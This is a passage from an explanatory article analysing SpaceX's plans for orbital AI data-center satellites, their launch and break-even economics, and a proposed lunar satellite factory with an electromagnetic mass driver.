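That is 120 times what SpaceX's Colossus complexes provide. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. Starmind would use about two and a half times that average, and slightly more than the 108 gigawatts the agency expected data centers to average in 2030. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) put the number of AI chips at tens of millions and potentially up to 100 million. A million satellites with 72 chips each would carry 72 million.

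SpaceX expects to fit 30 to 50 AI1s on a Starship, according to InternetUA's *Мільйон супутників для ШІ* (2026). A million satellites would take 20,000 to 33,000 launches. If each lasts five years, SpaceX would then have to replace 200,000 a year, which would take 11 to 18 launches a day. At one Starship launch every 33 days, it could put up about 550 satellites a year, with a combined 66 megawatts, about the size of one ordinary data center.

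SpaceX's later target of adding 100 gigawatts a year is even more ambitious. It told investors that this would take thousands of launches and about a million tonnes of cargo, compared with the 2,213 tonnes it put into orbit in all of 2025. The estimate also assumes satellites that deliver over 100 kilowatts per tonne. At AI1's 70 kilowatts per tonne, satellites with the same computing power would weigh about 1.4 million tonnes. Customers may not want that much computing power either. In the forecast van Berkel uses, the whole world adds well under 100 gigawatts of AI data centers in 2030.

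Astronomers worry about so many large, bright objects crossing the sky, and the satellites' waste heat would interfere with infrared telescopes. Old satellites burn up in the atmosphere and leave fine particles of aluminum oxide. US government scientists simulated 10,000 tonnes of satellites burning up each year and found temperature changes of about 1.5°C high in the atmosphere. Replacing a million AI1s every five years would burn up about 400,000 tonnes a year, 40 times as much as in the simulation.

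### Gigasat and Terafab

SpaceX plans to build the satellites in Bastrop, Texas, where it already makes Starlink's home terminals. The expanded site, Gigasat, would have over 11 million square feet (about a million square meters) of factory space on more than 1,000 acres and would also make the satellites' huge solar panels. The Decoder reported that SpaceX wants to reach meaningful production there by the end of 2027. SpaceX already builds more satellites than anyone else.

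Terafab, the planned chip factory, is much less certain. SpaceX announced the project with Tesla in March 2026, and Intel joined in April. Musk described a building of 100 million square feet, about ten times the size of Tesla's factory in Austin. The long-term goal is to make a terawatt of computing hardware a year, enough for more than eight million AI1s. A company linked to Musk has been buying land for the factory in Grimes County, Texas.

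SpaceX's agreement with Tesla is only a general framework, however. The companies still have to negotiate each project separately, and as of June they hadn't set any timelines, milestones or budgets. Making advanced chips is also one of the hardest kinds of manufacturing, and neither company has run a leading-edge chip factory. AI1 doesn't depend on them making their own chips, because the satellite can use chips from any manufacturer, according to Notebookcheck.

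### Nvidia's chips and the launch date

SpaceX has chosen Nvidia for the first satellites. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin computing system that it redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026). It contains 72 Rubin AI chips and 36 Vera processors, the same as a rack on the ground. Nvidia is aiming for a third of that rack's weight and volume (GeekRadar, *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box*, 2026).

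The weight reduction is essential because an ordinary rack of this type weighs well over a tonne, which would leave too little of AI1's two tonnes for the panels and radiators. The one-third figure is still a target, and Nvidia has so far published renderings of the enclosure.

SpaceX has given several dates for the first launch:

- In its filing of 1 June 2026, it expected to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028".
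- Later in June, InternetUA reported that two AI1 prototypes would launch in early 2027.
- On 24 August, Musk said that the first satellites with Nvidia chips would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, with large-scale deployment in 2028, according to 21世纪经济报道's *马斯克首批AI卫星采用英伟达芯片，将于明年第四季度发射* (2026).
- On 10 September, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told a Goldman Sachs conference that the company was aiming for 2027.

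According to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026), Kyber Galaxy was still due to launch in 2027 as of early December. The prototypes may have slipped by most of a year, or SpaceX may still plan to fly an earlier pair with other chips. A launch of one or two satellites in late 2027 looks achievable, since Starship has already reached orbit and released satellites. Large-scale deployment in 2028 is much less likely, because the factory would have just started up and SpaceX would need to fly Starship far more often.

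### Rivals and the chips already in orbit

The startup Starcloud launched an older Nvidia AI chip, the H100, on its test satellite Starcloud-1 in November 2025 and ran one of Google's language models on it, according to Particle News. The test showed that a powerful commercial chip can survive launch and do useful work in orbit, but it didn't address AI1's main difficulty, powering and cooling 72 newer chips at once. Starcloud plans a second test in 2027 with several processors and its own power and cooling systems, and has applied to launch up to 88,000 satellites.

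Google's plan, Project Suncatcher, is more cautious than SpaceX's but more ambitious in one respect. It calls for a cluster of 81 satellites flying within a kilometer of the cluster's center, close enough for very fast laser links. If that works, a cluster could take on jobs too large for one satellite. *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google booked a launch on Blue Origin's New Glenn. Project Suncatcher therefore also has to wait for that rocket to return to service.

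*The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that Blue Origin had also spent more than a year working on technology for orbital data centers. Chinese groups already have a small network in orbit. In May 2025 Zhejiang Lab and the company ADA Space launched 12 computing satellites, the first of a planned 2,800. These are much weaker than AI1 and mainly process data in space instead of sending all of it to the ground. Van Berkel also found that the figures in a Tsinghua University proposal for a larger computing network were orders of magnitude too small for AI data centers.

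SpaceX's competitors can buy suitable hardware from Nvidia too. In March 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced a smaller space module based on the Rubin chip and named Starcloud and five other space companies as users of its products. Payload noted that the module wasn't yet on sale. SpaceX's advantage over all of them is that it can launch its satellites at cost, while Starcloud and Google have to pay another company's launch prices.

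### The price at which orbit matches the ground

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data center, although Musk's economic argument starts with free sunlight. Van Berkel estimates that a 1-gigawatt site costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run, including $0.6 billion for energy. Over five years, energy is 5% to 8% of the total. *When to compute in space* (2025) repeats a claim that electricity accounts for 40% to 60% of a data center's annual expenses. This higher share is compatible with van Berkel's figures because annual expenses leave out construction and chips.

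SpaceX could save much more on everything other than the chips. In van Berkel's breakdown, electrical equipment, cooling, land and buildings on Earth cost $26 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives a wider range for roughly the same items, $10 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt of computing. The chips cost about the same on Earth or in orbit, so orbit is cheaper only if SpaceX can build and launch the rest of the satellite for less than these items cost.

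Van Berkel estimates that launch would cost only $2 billion per gigawatt. He assumes a price of $200 per kilogram and uses Musk's expected 100 kilowatts per tonne. At AI1's 70 kilowatts per tonne, the cost would be $2.9 billion, which is still modest. The launch price per kilogram affects the total far more than the satellites' weight does. SpaceX's filing cites a NASA figure of about $2,700 per kilogram for the first Falcon 9. At that price, launching a gigawatt of AI1s would cost nearly $39 billion, about as much as the most expensive ground infrastructure. SpaceX wants Starship to cut launch costs by at least 99% from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, which would bring the price to $185 or less.

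The break-even price also depends on what the satellite costs to build. AI1 provides 0.07 kilowatts per kilogram, so:

break-even launch price = (ground cost per kilowatt × 0.07) − cost of building a kilogram of satellite

The table assumes, for illustration, that SpaceX can build the satellite, without its chips, for $500 per kilogram. The middle column assumes that a satellite and a ground facility last equally long. The right-hand column more realistically assumes that the ground facility lasts 15 years and uses $600 of electricity per kilowatt each year, and that SpaceX has to launch three satellites in that time.

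| Ground cost per kilowatt | Break-even with equal lifetimes | Break-even with new satellites every five years |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $200 per kg | None; orbit costs more even with free launches |
| $25,000 | $1,250 per kg | About $290 per kg |
| $40,000 | $2,300 per kg | About $640 per kg |

Google reached a similar conclusion in its 2025 paper on Suncatcher. It estimated that launch prices could fall to about $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, and that launching a satellite would then cost roughly as much per kilowatt per year as electricity for a data center on the ground. That date is much later than Musk's forecast of 2028 or early 2029.

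SpaceX needs cheap satellites as well as cheap launches. If the satellites cost $1,000 per kilogram to build instead of $500, orbit would beat only the most expensive ground sites, and only if launches cost less than about $140 per kilogram. Gigasat may therefore matter to the business as much as Starship. Lighter or longer-lasting satellites could also improve SpaceX's odds. Competitors on the ground will be cutting their costs too, and SpaceX itself says it built Colossus II for considerably less than the industry norm.

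At $200 per kilogram, launching a Starship with 100 tonnes of cargo would have to cost $20 million. SpaceX can't get near that without reusing both stages of the rocket many times, and it has yet to refly an upper stage. The company acknowledged in its filing that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". It also claimed in the filing to have "already solved the hardest part" of developing them. Sam Altman, head of its rival OpenAI, has questioned whether Starmind could supply a meaningful amount of computing.

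A few hundred satellites could be useful long before they are cheap, because SpaceX would learn how well the chips and radiators hold up. The price has to fall before SpaceX can build the million-satellite network. Musk believes SpaceX could eventually launch a terawatt of AI satellites a year from Earth, which would mean launching about 10 million tonnes of cargo a year even if each tonne provided 100 kilowatts. To go beyond a terawatt a year, he wants to make the satellites on the moon.

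## The proposed satellite factory on the moon

SpaceX has described its lunar factory only in outline, first in Musk's memo of February 2026, then in the documents for its share sale in June and on its first earnings call in August. It says manufacturing on the moon would make AI satellites cheaper and get around limits on materials and energy on Earth.

### The plan in the share-sale documents

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, sets out the order of work. SpaceX would land cargo first, then astronauts, and build up to a continuous flow of both. It would then mine and process lunar rock to produce solar power equipment, and make water and fuel on the moon. Factories would make most of each satellite's mass from lunar materials, while chips and other light parts would come from Earth. An electromagnetic launcher called a mass driver would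 send the finished satellites into space.

SpaceX doesn't name the raw materials in this description. They are likely to include aluminum for frames, wiring and radiators, silicon for solar cells, and perhaps titanium for parts that need to be strong and light. Regolith contains all three, in amounts that vary by location. Soil in some of the dark plains on the moon's near side contains up to about 10% titanium oxide, compared with well under 1% in the highlands, which include the south pole. A factory at NASA's base would have good sunlight and plenty of aluminum but almost no titanium, so it probably wouldn't use any.

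The filing is inconsistent about where the chips would be made. The main description has them coming from Earth, but elsewhere SpaceX lists "advanced chips" among the things a lunar economy might produce. Making them on the moon would be far harder than anything else in the plan. A chip factory needs hundreds of very pure chemicals and some of the most complicated machines ever built, which technicians constantly adjust and repair.

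### Musk's statements in August

The factory came up on SpaceX's earnings call of 4 August because an analyst asked Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, how robots fit into its business. She replied that they would increase demand for Starlink connections. Musk then said that robots would "scale up manufacturing on the Moon", and that this would allow SpaceX to build the launcher (transcript, SpaceX, 2026).

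Musk said that with a launcher and "solar and radiator production on the Moon", SpaceX could probably launch 1,000 times "the economy of Earth in terms of intelligence" to space, and maybe a million times. He admitted that this "sounds totally nuts". He didn't explain how he would measure an economy in units of intelligence, so the figures are better treated as a sign of his enthusiasm than as a forecast.

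The factories would make the satellites' solar panels and radiators, as Wall correctly explains in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (2026). These are AI1's largest parts and much simpler than its computers, so they are a sensible place to start. Kovac, in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, misread the phrase about radiators as referring to energy production based on radiation.

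Musk gave no date for the factory on the call, saying only that it would come "faster than you think", and the filing's account of it doesn't include one either. Shotwell gave dates for some earlier steps. She expected a Starship docking with NASA's Orion capsule in 2027, then an uncrewed cargo flight to the moon, and a landing with astronauts in 2028.

Musk's other predictions on the call are a reason for caution. He thought Starship would probably be flying at least once a day within about a year. Four months later, the shortest gap between flights of the current version was 46 days.

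### What SpaceX told investors could go wrong

SpaceX's written statements were much more cautious. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported in April that a draft of the filing called the technology for orbital data centers and moon settlements unproven. The June version also mentions "technologies that do not exist" and lists the lunar economy among the initiatives that may depend on them. SpaceX wrote that a timeline for lunar industry may be "difficult or impossible to determine".

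US law requires companies to list such risks, and Reuters notes that the warnings also protect them from lawsuits. Companies therefore warn about almost anything, but some of SpaceX's warnings are quite specific. It mentions moving heavy equipment to the surface, storing power, processing material at commercial scale, and running machines in extreme temperatures, radiation and dust. It says it must first be able to extract water ice reliably.

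SpaceX also declined to estimate the size of the lunar market, although it estimated its other markets at $28.5 trillion. It listed manufacturing on the moon among industries that "do not exist today". City AM's headline called the prospectus vague (*SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions*, 2026).

### Digging

Interlune (2026), a company that wants to mine the moon, argues that any project there depends on digging and processing regolith in industrial quantities. Interlune hopes to make money from this work, but the amount of soil required supports its claim. Highland soil is roughly 14% aluminum by weight, so even a perfect process would need about seven tonnes of soil for each tonne of aluminum. All sample-return missions combined have brought back less than 400 kilograms of material from the moon.

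Digging is harder on the moon because an excavator uses its weight to push the blade into the ground, and there it has only a sixth of its weight on Earth. Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center have built small excavators with drums that turn in opposite directions, so the digging forces largely cancel, and tested them in crushed rock mixed to resemble lunar soil. In 2025 Interlune and Vermeer, a maker of construction equipment, showed a full-size prototype excavator designed to take in 100 tonnes of soil an hour.

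Astronauts and robots have scooped and drilled small samples on the moon. In March 2025, an instrument on Firefly's Blue Ghost lander collected soil by blowing it into a container with compressed gas. None of this equipment had to work for months, as an excavator supplying a factory would.

Interlune's planned first product is helium-3, a rare form of helium used to cool some quantum computers. SpaceX is also interested in exports, and in its filing it mentions more than a million tons of "rare materials" with uses in quantum computing and nuclear energy, presumably also helium-3. A helium mine would have to dig up huge amounts of soil for very little gas, so the leftover soil could supply a nearby metal plant.

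### Getting metal out of rock

Nearly all the metal in regolith is combined with oxygen. Smelters on Earth separate aluminum from oxygen with electricity, but they use carbon electrodes, which burn away, and a bath of molten fluoride salts. Carbon and fluorine are scarce on the moon. Molten regolith electrolysis avoids the need for both by melting the soil itself and passing a current through it:

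1. A heater melts the regolith at around 1,600°C. The liquid contains charged atoms, or ions, and conducts electricity.
2. At the positive electrode, oxygen ions give up electrons and bubble off as gas: 2 O²⁻ → O₂ + 4 e⁻.
3. At the negative electrode, metal ions pick up electrons and become liquid metal. For aluminum, the reaction is Al³⁺ + 3 e⁻ → Al.
4. The operator raises the voltage in stages. Iron separates first, then silicon, and aluminum needs a higher voltage still.

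The stages overlap, so each batch is a mixture that needs further refining. The oxygen, which makes up more than 40% of the soil's weight, is also valuable because a Starship's propellant is mostly oxygen.

The melt corrodes almost any container, and the positive electrode has to survive white-hot oxygen. Researchers have made the electrode from iridium, one of the rarest metals on Earth. A large cell could protect its walls by keeping the outer layer of regolith frozen, so that the soil acts as its own container. This is harder in a small cell because it loses heat too quickly.

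Teams at MIT, NASA and the Houston company Lunar Resources have worked on the process with simulated regolith. European researchers chose a cooler method, using a bath of calcium chloride salt at about 950°C. In a study led from the University of Glasgow, they removed 96% of the oxygen from simulated regolith, leaving a metal alloy powder. The salt would have to come from Earth, though the plant could reuse most of it. Nobody has tried either method on the moon, where low gravity will slow the bubbles rising from the melt and could leave gas clinging to the electrode.

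### Solar cells

Blue Origin has done the most relevant work on solar cells. Its Blue Alchemist project uses molten regolith electrolysis to produce iron, silicon and aluminum. In February 2023 the company announced that it had been making solar cells and wire from simulated regolith since 2021. It said it could purify the silicon to more than 99.999% without water or toxic chemicals, and make protective glass from the by-products.

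NASA gave the project about $35 million in 2023. In September 2025 Blue Origin said the design had passed a critical review, and it planned to test the system in simulated lunar conditions in 2026. The company wants to build power stations for use on the moon, where heavy panels are acceptable because they don't have to be launched off the surface.

Researchers at the University of Potsdam instead melted simulated regolith into glass and coated it with perovskite, a light-absorbing material that works in extremely thin layers. In 2025 they estimated that this would cut the weight of material brought from Earth by about 99%. The perovskite would still come from Earth, but a kilogram covers a large area.

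Both projects show that lunar soil is a suitable raw material for solar cells. SpaceX would need far more of them, since each AI1 satellite carries about 600 square meters. To build 100,000 satellites a year, a tenth of the planned million-satellite network, the factory would have to produce 60 square kilometers of cells in that time.

The panels would also have to be thin. A layer of glass one millimeter thick over 600 square meters weighs about 1.5 tonnes, three quarters of AI1's total weight. At a tenth of a millimeter, it weighs 150 kilograms. Rolling, cutting and folding glass that thin without cracking it is difficult even in a staffed factory.

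### Radiators, frames and the remaining parts

Radiators should be easier to make. AI1's 110 square meters of radiator would weigh about 300 kilograms if SpaceX made them from aluminum sheet one millimeter thick. Rolling sheet and drawing wire are old techniques, and the lunar vacuum would help with welding, because hot aluminum reacts with air. But coolant has to flow through the panel for years, so the robots would need to make long channels that don't leak.

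In 2024 a European 3D printer on the International Space Station made its first metal parts, using steel wire delivered by a cargo ship. A lunar factory would first have to make its own feedstock, and the quality would vary with the soil it came from.

Many smaller parts would still come from Earth. The moon has little copper, nitrogen or carbon, which rules out making ordinary wiring, many coolants and almost all plastics there. Aluminum can replace copper in cables, but lasers, motors, pumps, batteries and circuit boards have no simple substitutes. Each part is light, but together they could determine whether the factory is worth building.

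### A workforce of robots

Musk hasn't said which robots would do the work. Wall presumes Musk is counting on Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. A humanoid can use tools and workstations designed for people, which helps in a plant that keeps changing, but specialized machines would be faster and lighter for rolling sheet or laying out solar cells.

People on Earth could help control the robots, but a radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the moon, so they would wait at least 2.6 seconds to see the result of each command. Soviet operators drove the Lunokhod rovers this way in the early 1970s. Remote control works for driving, inspecting and solving occasional problems, but it would be very slow for delicate assembly. The robots would have to do most of the routine work on their own.

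SpaceX's own manufacturing rules make the plan harder to carry out. Its filing describes a five-step method called "The Algorithm", in which automation comes last and applies only to processes that already work, but a factory on the moon would have to run automatically almost from the first day. SpaceX could rehearse on Earth with simulated soil and vacuum chambers, but it can reproduce lunar gravity only for a few seconds in a drop tower or about 20 to 30 seconds at a time in an aircraft.

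Robots have driven, drilled and taken samples on the moon, but they have never assembled or repaired a machine there. Even highly automated car factories depend on technicians to clear jams and replace worn parts. The first lunar factory would probably need a crew nearby, which is one reason NASA's base could be useful to SpaceX.

### Power and dust

Making metal takes a lot of electricity. If the factory used 20 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of satellite, somewhat more than a modern smelter needs for aluminum, a two-tonne AI1 would take 40,000 kilowatt-hours. NASA's first power system, at 5 kilowatts, would need 11 months to supply that. Making 100,000 satellites a year would take about 460 megawatts around the clock. Pure silicon for solar cells takes considerably more energy per kilogram, so the real figure would be higher.

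AI1's panels generate 150 kilowatts, so they would produce those 40,000 kilowatt-hours in 11 days of sunlight. A factory that kept its first panels for itself could therefore increase its power supply quickly without landing much more equipment from Earth, which is one of the better arguments for the plan.

Most places on the moon and Mars don't have constant sunlight, although SpaceX's filing describes using "constant solar exposure" there. A factory that used just 1 megawatt would need 336 megawatt-hours of storage to run through a 14-day lunar night. Batteries that hold 200 watt-hours per kilogram would weigh 1,680 tonnes, enough to fill 17 Starships. On a sunny ridge near the south pole, where the factory might have to get through 120 hours of darkness, the batteries would weigh 600 tonnes.

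If the factory shut down at night, its melting cells would freeze, and restarting them every month would waste energy and crack equipment. A nuclear reactor would avoid the problem. In 2025 NASA asked companies for a lunar reactor of at least 100 kilowatts. A 100-kilowatt reactor could power the production of about 22 AI1s a year.

Dust would settle on the factory's panels and radiators and get into bearings, rollers and seals. Apollo astronauts found that lunar dust wore through material and clogged fittings within days. In March 2025, NASA tested an electrodynamic dust shield on the Blue Ghost lander. The shield uses electric fields to push dust off a surface, and it cleared glass and radiator samples. That should protect panels, but it won't clean the inside of a gearbox. Each arriving Starship would also blast dust across the site, so SpaceX would need landing pads some distance away.

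### Would it save any launches?

Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that the idea isn't ludicrous and would probably make economic sense. He pointed to NASA's plans for a base with a reactor and to the moon's low gravity, which means launches need less fuel. In his view, "the most expensive part of a launch is the fuel".

Musk is right that leaving the moon takes much less energy than leaving Earth, but his point about cost is weaker. SpaceX hopes that the price of reaching orbit will "eventually approach the cost of fuel", which means fuel is only a small part of the price today. The satellites' chips and the factory itself would also first have to be shipped from Earth to the moon, which is expensive.

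Comparing masses shows how much this matters. Let M be the mass of a satellite and f the share of that mass made on the moon. A factory of mass F, including spare parts, makes N satellites over its life. For each tonne landed on the moon, SpaceX has to put r tonnes of cargo and propellant into Earth orbit.

Launching the satellites directly puts N × M tonnes into orbit. The moon route needs r × [N × M × (1 − f) + F] tonnes, because SpaceX has to land the imported parts and the factory. Dividing both by r × N × M gives the condition under which the moon route needs less:

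(1 − f) + F/(N × M) < 1/r

With ten tankers per landing, r is about 11, so the right-hand side is about 9%. Even if the factory weighed nothing, SpaceX would have to make at least 91% of each satellite on the moon. For a two-tonne AI1, it could bring at most about 180 kilograms from Earth.

The computer alone could exceed that. Nvidia wants the space version of its 72-chip rack to weigh a third as much as the ordinary version. Assuming, for illustration, that the ordinary rack weighs 1.4 tonnes, the space version would weigh about 470 kilograms, or 23% of the satellite. Importing it to the moon would take 2.6 tonnes in Earth orbit for each tonne of satellite, so launching the whole satellite from Earth would be easier. For the factory to be worthwhile, SpaceX would have to import little more than bare chips and circuit boards, and make the housings, cooling plates and cables on the moon.

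The factory's mass makes the target even harder to meet. The last column of the table applies if SpaceX makes 95% of each satellite on the moon.

| r | Situation | Smallest local share, with a weightless factory | Satellites needed per tonne of factory, at a 95% local share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 20 tankers per landing | 95.2% | The moon route never wins |
| 11 | Ten tankers per landing | 90.9% | 24 tonnes |
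| 9 | No propellant lost or held in reserve | 88.9% | 16 tonnes |
| 6 | Lunar oxygen used for the final descent | 83.3% | 9 tonnes |

With r at 11, a 10,000-tonne factory would have to make about 244,000 tonnes of satellites, or 122,000 AI1s, before it saved any mass. SpaceX would need to land 100 fully loaded Starships to deliver the factory.

The last row shows that ships supplying the factory could leave Earth with much less propellant if they picked up lunar oxygen in orbit around the moon for the descent. SpaceX would first have to get that oxygen up to lunar orbit. It could also reuse the landers. Each one leaves roughly 100 tonnes of empty ship on the surface, mostly steel, which the formula counts as worthless.

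The comparison leaves out the mass of the launcher, unless F includes it, and the cost of running a factory where repairs are so hard. It also doesn't account for the delay, since SpaceX would have to pay for the factory years before the first satellite left. Finally, it doesn't include what a satellite launched from the moon would need to reach its Earth orbit.

That last assumption is a serious problem for low orbits like AI1's. A satellite coming from the moon has to slow down to stay in a low orbit, and with argon thrusters like Starlink's, this would take about 0.3 tonnes of argon per tonne of satellite. If the argon came from Earth, it would be about three times the 9% allowance. The satellites could instead use a propellant made on the moon, or stay in much higher orbits and accept a longer signal delay. Braking in the upper atmosphere would also save propellant, but it would be risky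 with wings 70 meters across.

### A factory that builds itself

The result looks much better if the factory can make most of its own equipment. A 1980 NASA summer study described such a factory on the moon, which would start from a 100-tonne "seed" and copy its own machines. In the 1970s, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill had proposed building large structures in space from lunar material launched by a mass driver.

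Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, then at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, gave the most optimistic numbers in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013). In their model, 12 tonnes of equipment landed over about 20 years could grow into an industry with 156 tonnes of machines and 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes landed, the industry could reach as much as 40,000 tonnes of machines and 100,000 robots. They expected its capacity to grow later to millions of times that of US industry, so Musk's multiples aren't entirely new.

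If the model is right, F becomes almost negligible, because 41 tonnes would fit in less than half a Starship. But the model relies on machines making better machines, generation after generation, until the industry needs nothing from Earth. No factory on Earth comes close to copying itself, even with suppliers and repair crews nearby. SpaceX could still greatly reduce the mass it had to land by using robots to make only the heavy, simple parts, such as frames, rails and solar panels.

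### Limits on Earth

SpaceX's other reason for going to the moon is that Earth may not be able to supply enough satellites. If the first shortage is of solar panels, metal or energy for factories, making satellites on the moon could be worthwhile even if it takes more launches. If launch capacity runs out first, the formula still applies, and the moon route is worthwhile only if it uses less launch capacity per satellite than launching from Earth.

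SpaceX told investors that it doesn't expect material supply constraints for space solar panels as it works toward 100 gigawatts of satellites a year. Launches would become a problem later, when production reached one terawatt of satellites, or 10 million tonnes, a year, which Musk sees as Starship's eventual capacity.

About 302 million of Musk's restricted shares depend partly on completing data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The satellites needed would weigh a billion tonnes and take a century to launch from Earth at that rate. Musk therefore has a financial interest in lunar production, or something equally ambitious.

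The upper figure in his February memo, 1,000 terawatts a year, would require making 10 billion tonnes of satellites annually, about five times the world's steel production. If SpaceX used all 10 million tonnes of its launch capacity to supply the factory, it could land about 900,000 tonnes of imported parts a year with r at 11, or about 90 grams per tonne of satellite. That is far too little for the 100 kilowatts' worth of chips, and their circuit boards, in each tonne. At that scale SpaceX would have to make the chips on the moon too.

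A shortage of chips could stop the plan much earlier. Terafab's long-term goal is to make one terawatt of chips a year, and Musk estimates that SpaceX could launch at least that much from Earth. As long as the chips come from Earth, a lunar factory would add capacity only once SpaceX had found a supply larger than Terafab's.

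## The proposed electromagnetic launcher on the moon

SpaceX could carry finished satellites off the moon in Starships, but the fuel would cancel out the benefit of building them there. A ship that weighs 100 tonnes empty and carries 100 tonnes of satellites needs about 180 tonnes of propellant to escape the moon's gravity, even if it never returns. About 40 tonnes of that is methane. Unless SpaceX found enough carbon in the polar ice to make the methane, it would have to import 0.4 tonnes for each tonne of satellite. If each moon landing requires ten tankers, that is more than four times what the factory can import per tonne of satellite before launching from Earth becomes easier.

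SpaceX therefore wants to launch the satellites with an electric mass driver. The physics is simple and the moon is a good place for one, but nobody has built a launcher that can move a load this large at the necessary speed.

### Coils, a carrier and a long track

A mass driver is a long row of electric coils along a track. The load rides in a carrier that has its own magnet and floats without touching the track. A controller switches on the coil just ahead of the carrier, and the coil's magnetic field pulls the carrier forward. As the carrier passes, the controller reverses the current so the same coil pushes it from behind. The carrier gains a little speed at every coil. Near the end of the track, it passes a coil 10 centimeters long in about 42 millionths of a second, so the switching has to be extremely precise.

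The carrier releases the load at launch speed. More coils then slow the carrier, working as generators to recover some of its energy, and it goes back for another load. An empty carrier can brake much harder than a satellite can accelerate, so the braking section can be short.

Mass drivers work differently from railguns, although David calls them "basically railguns" in *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon*. In a railgun, current flows through two rails and a sliding contact between them, which wears the rails out. A mass driver's carrier doesn't touch the track, so the track should last much longer.

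*Pure insanity* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Jaret Matthews, head of the rover company Astrolab, comparing the launcher to a high-speed train. Some trains use the same kind of motor. The fastest, a Japanese test train, reached 603 kilometers per hour, but the launcher would have to accelerate its payloads to 14 times that speed.

### Why the moon and not Earth

An object must reach 2.38 kilometers per second to escape the moon, compared with 11.2 to escape Earth. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, leaving the moon takes about 22 times less energy per kilogram. Matthews gives a figure of about 20 times.

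Air is an even bigger problem for a launcher on Earth. A rocket climbs through the thick lower atmosphere before it reaches its highest speeds, but a load from a mass driver is fastest at ground level. If it left at 11.2 kilometers per second, the air would press on it with more than 700 times normal atmospheric pressure. The moon has practically no air, so a load can leave almost horizontally and without a heat shield.

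### Energy, track length and power

The energy needed for each kilogram, before any losses, is:

energy = ½ × speed² = ½ × (2,380 m/s)² = 2.8 megajoules, or 0.79 kilowatt-hours

SpaceX's planned AI1 satellite weighs about two tonnes, so launching it would take about 1,570 kilowatt-hours. Its solar panels could supply that in ten and a half hours. Making the satellite would take at least 25 times as much energy, at the 20 kilowatt-hours per kilogram assumed for the factory.

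The length of the track depends on how hard the load can accelerate:

track length = speed² ÷ (2 × acceleration)

The table gives the acceleration in g, the strength of gravity on Earth.

| Acceleration | Track length | Time on the track | Average power for a one-tonne load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 29 km | 24 seconds | 0.12 gigawatts |
| 33 g | 8.7 km | 7.4 seconds | 0.39 gigawatts |
| 100 g | 2.9 km | 2.4 seconds | 1.2 gigawatts |
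| 1,800 g | 160 m | 0.13 seconds | 21 gigawatts |

A shorter track is easier to build but needs far more power. Launching a one-tonne load at 100 g would take about the output of a large nuclear reactor for 2.4 seconds. A two-tonne AI1 would take 2.3 gigawatts on average and twice that at the end of the track, because a constant force takes more power as the load speeds up. The carrier and electrical losses would add to these figures.

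SpaceX would have to store the energy between launches. Batteries hold a lot of energy for their weight but can't release it in two seconds. Supercapacitors can, but they typically hold only about 5 watt-hours per kilogram, so a bank of them for one AI1 launch would weigh more than 300 tonnes, or three full Starship loads. Heavy spinning rotors could also store the energy.

The average power is much less of a problem. Launching 100,000 satellites a year means one every five minutes, which takes about 18 megawatts before losses. The factory would already need at least 460 megawatts to make that many.

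### What the satellite has to survive

Rockets usually subject a satellite to less than 10 g. At 100 g, AI1 would load its supports as if it weighed 200 tonnes on Earth. SpaceX would have to fold the satellite's 70-meter wings into a tight stack and support every layer. Even the 150 kilograms of very thin glass in the solar panels would press down as if it weighed 15 tonnes.

The electronics may be the easier part. Guided artillery shells contain circuits that survive more than 10,000 g because their makers embed them in solid resin. But AI1's computer also has pumps and cooling channels, which engineers can't simply fill with resin. The computer would also need protection from the coils' changing magnetic fields, which can drive unwanted currents through its wiring.

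A 10 g track would be much gentler, but at 29 kilometers it would be longer than Shackleton Crater is wide. The moon's surface drops away by about 240 meters over that distance, so the track would have to follow the curve. Above about 1.7 kilometers per second, the carrier would fly off the track unless magnets held it down.

Temperature is a problem for a track of any length. Matthews told Gerut that a single piece of equipment can face extreme heat and cold at the same time. An aluminum track 2.9 kilometers long would grow by roughly 15 meters between the coldest and warmest temperatures near the south pole. Engineers could build it in sections with gaps between them, but they would still have to keep the sections precisely aligned. Dust in the path is also dangerous, because a gram of it would hit a load moving at full speed with about the energy of a rifle bullet.

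### Where the satellite goes next

A launcher on the moon's surface can't put a satellite into a stable lunar orbit alone. *Launching mass from the Moon helped by lunar gravity anomalies* (2024) explains that an unpowered load launched below escape speed normally falls back after one lap. The paper looks for launch sites where unevenness in the moon's gravity would keep the load up for several laps, giving another spacecraft time to catch it. A satellite with a rocket engine could raise its orbit halfway through the first lap, but electric thrusters are probably too weak to do so in time.

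This also makes a misfire dangerous. If some coils failed and a satellite left the track too slowly, it could come down anywhere along its path, including near the launcher. NASA would presumably want a say in where SpaceX builds the track if astronauts were living nearby.

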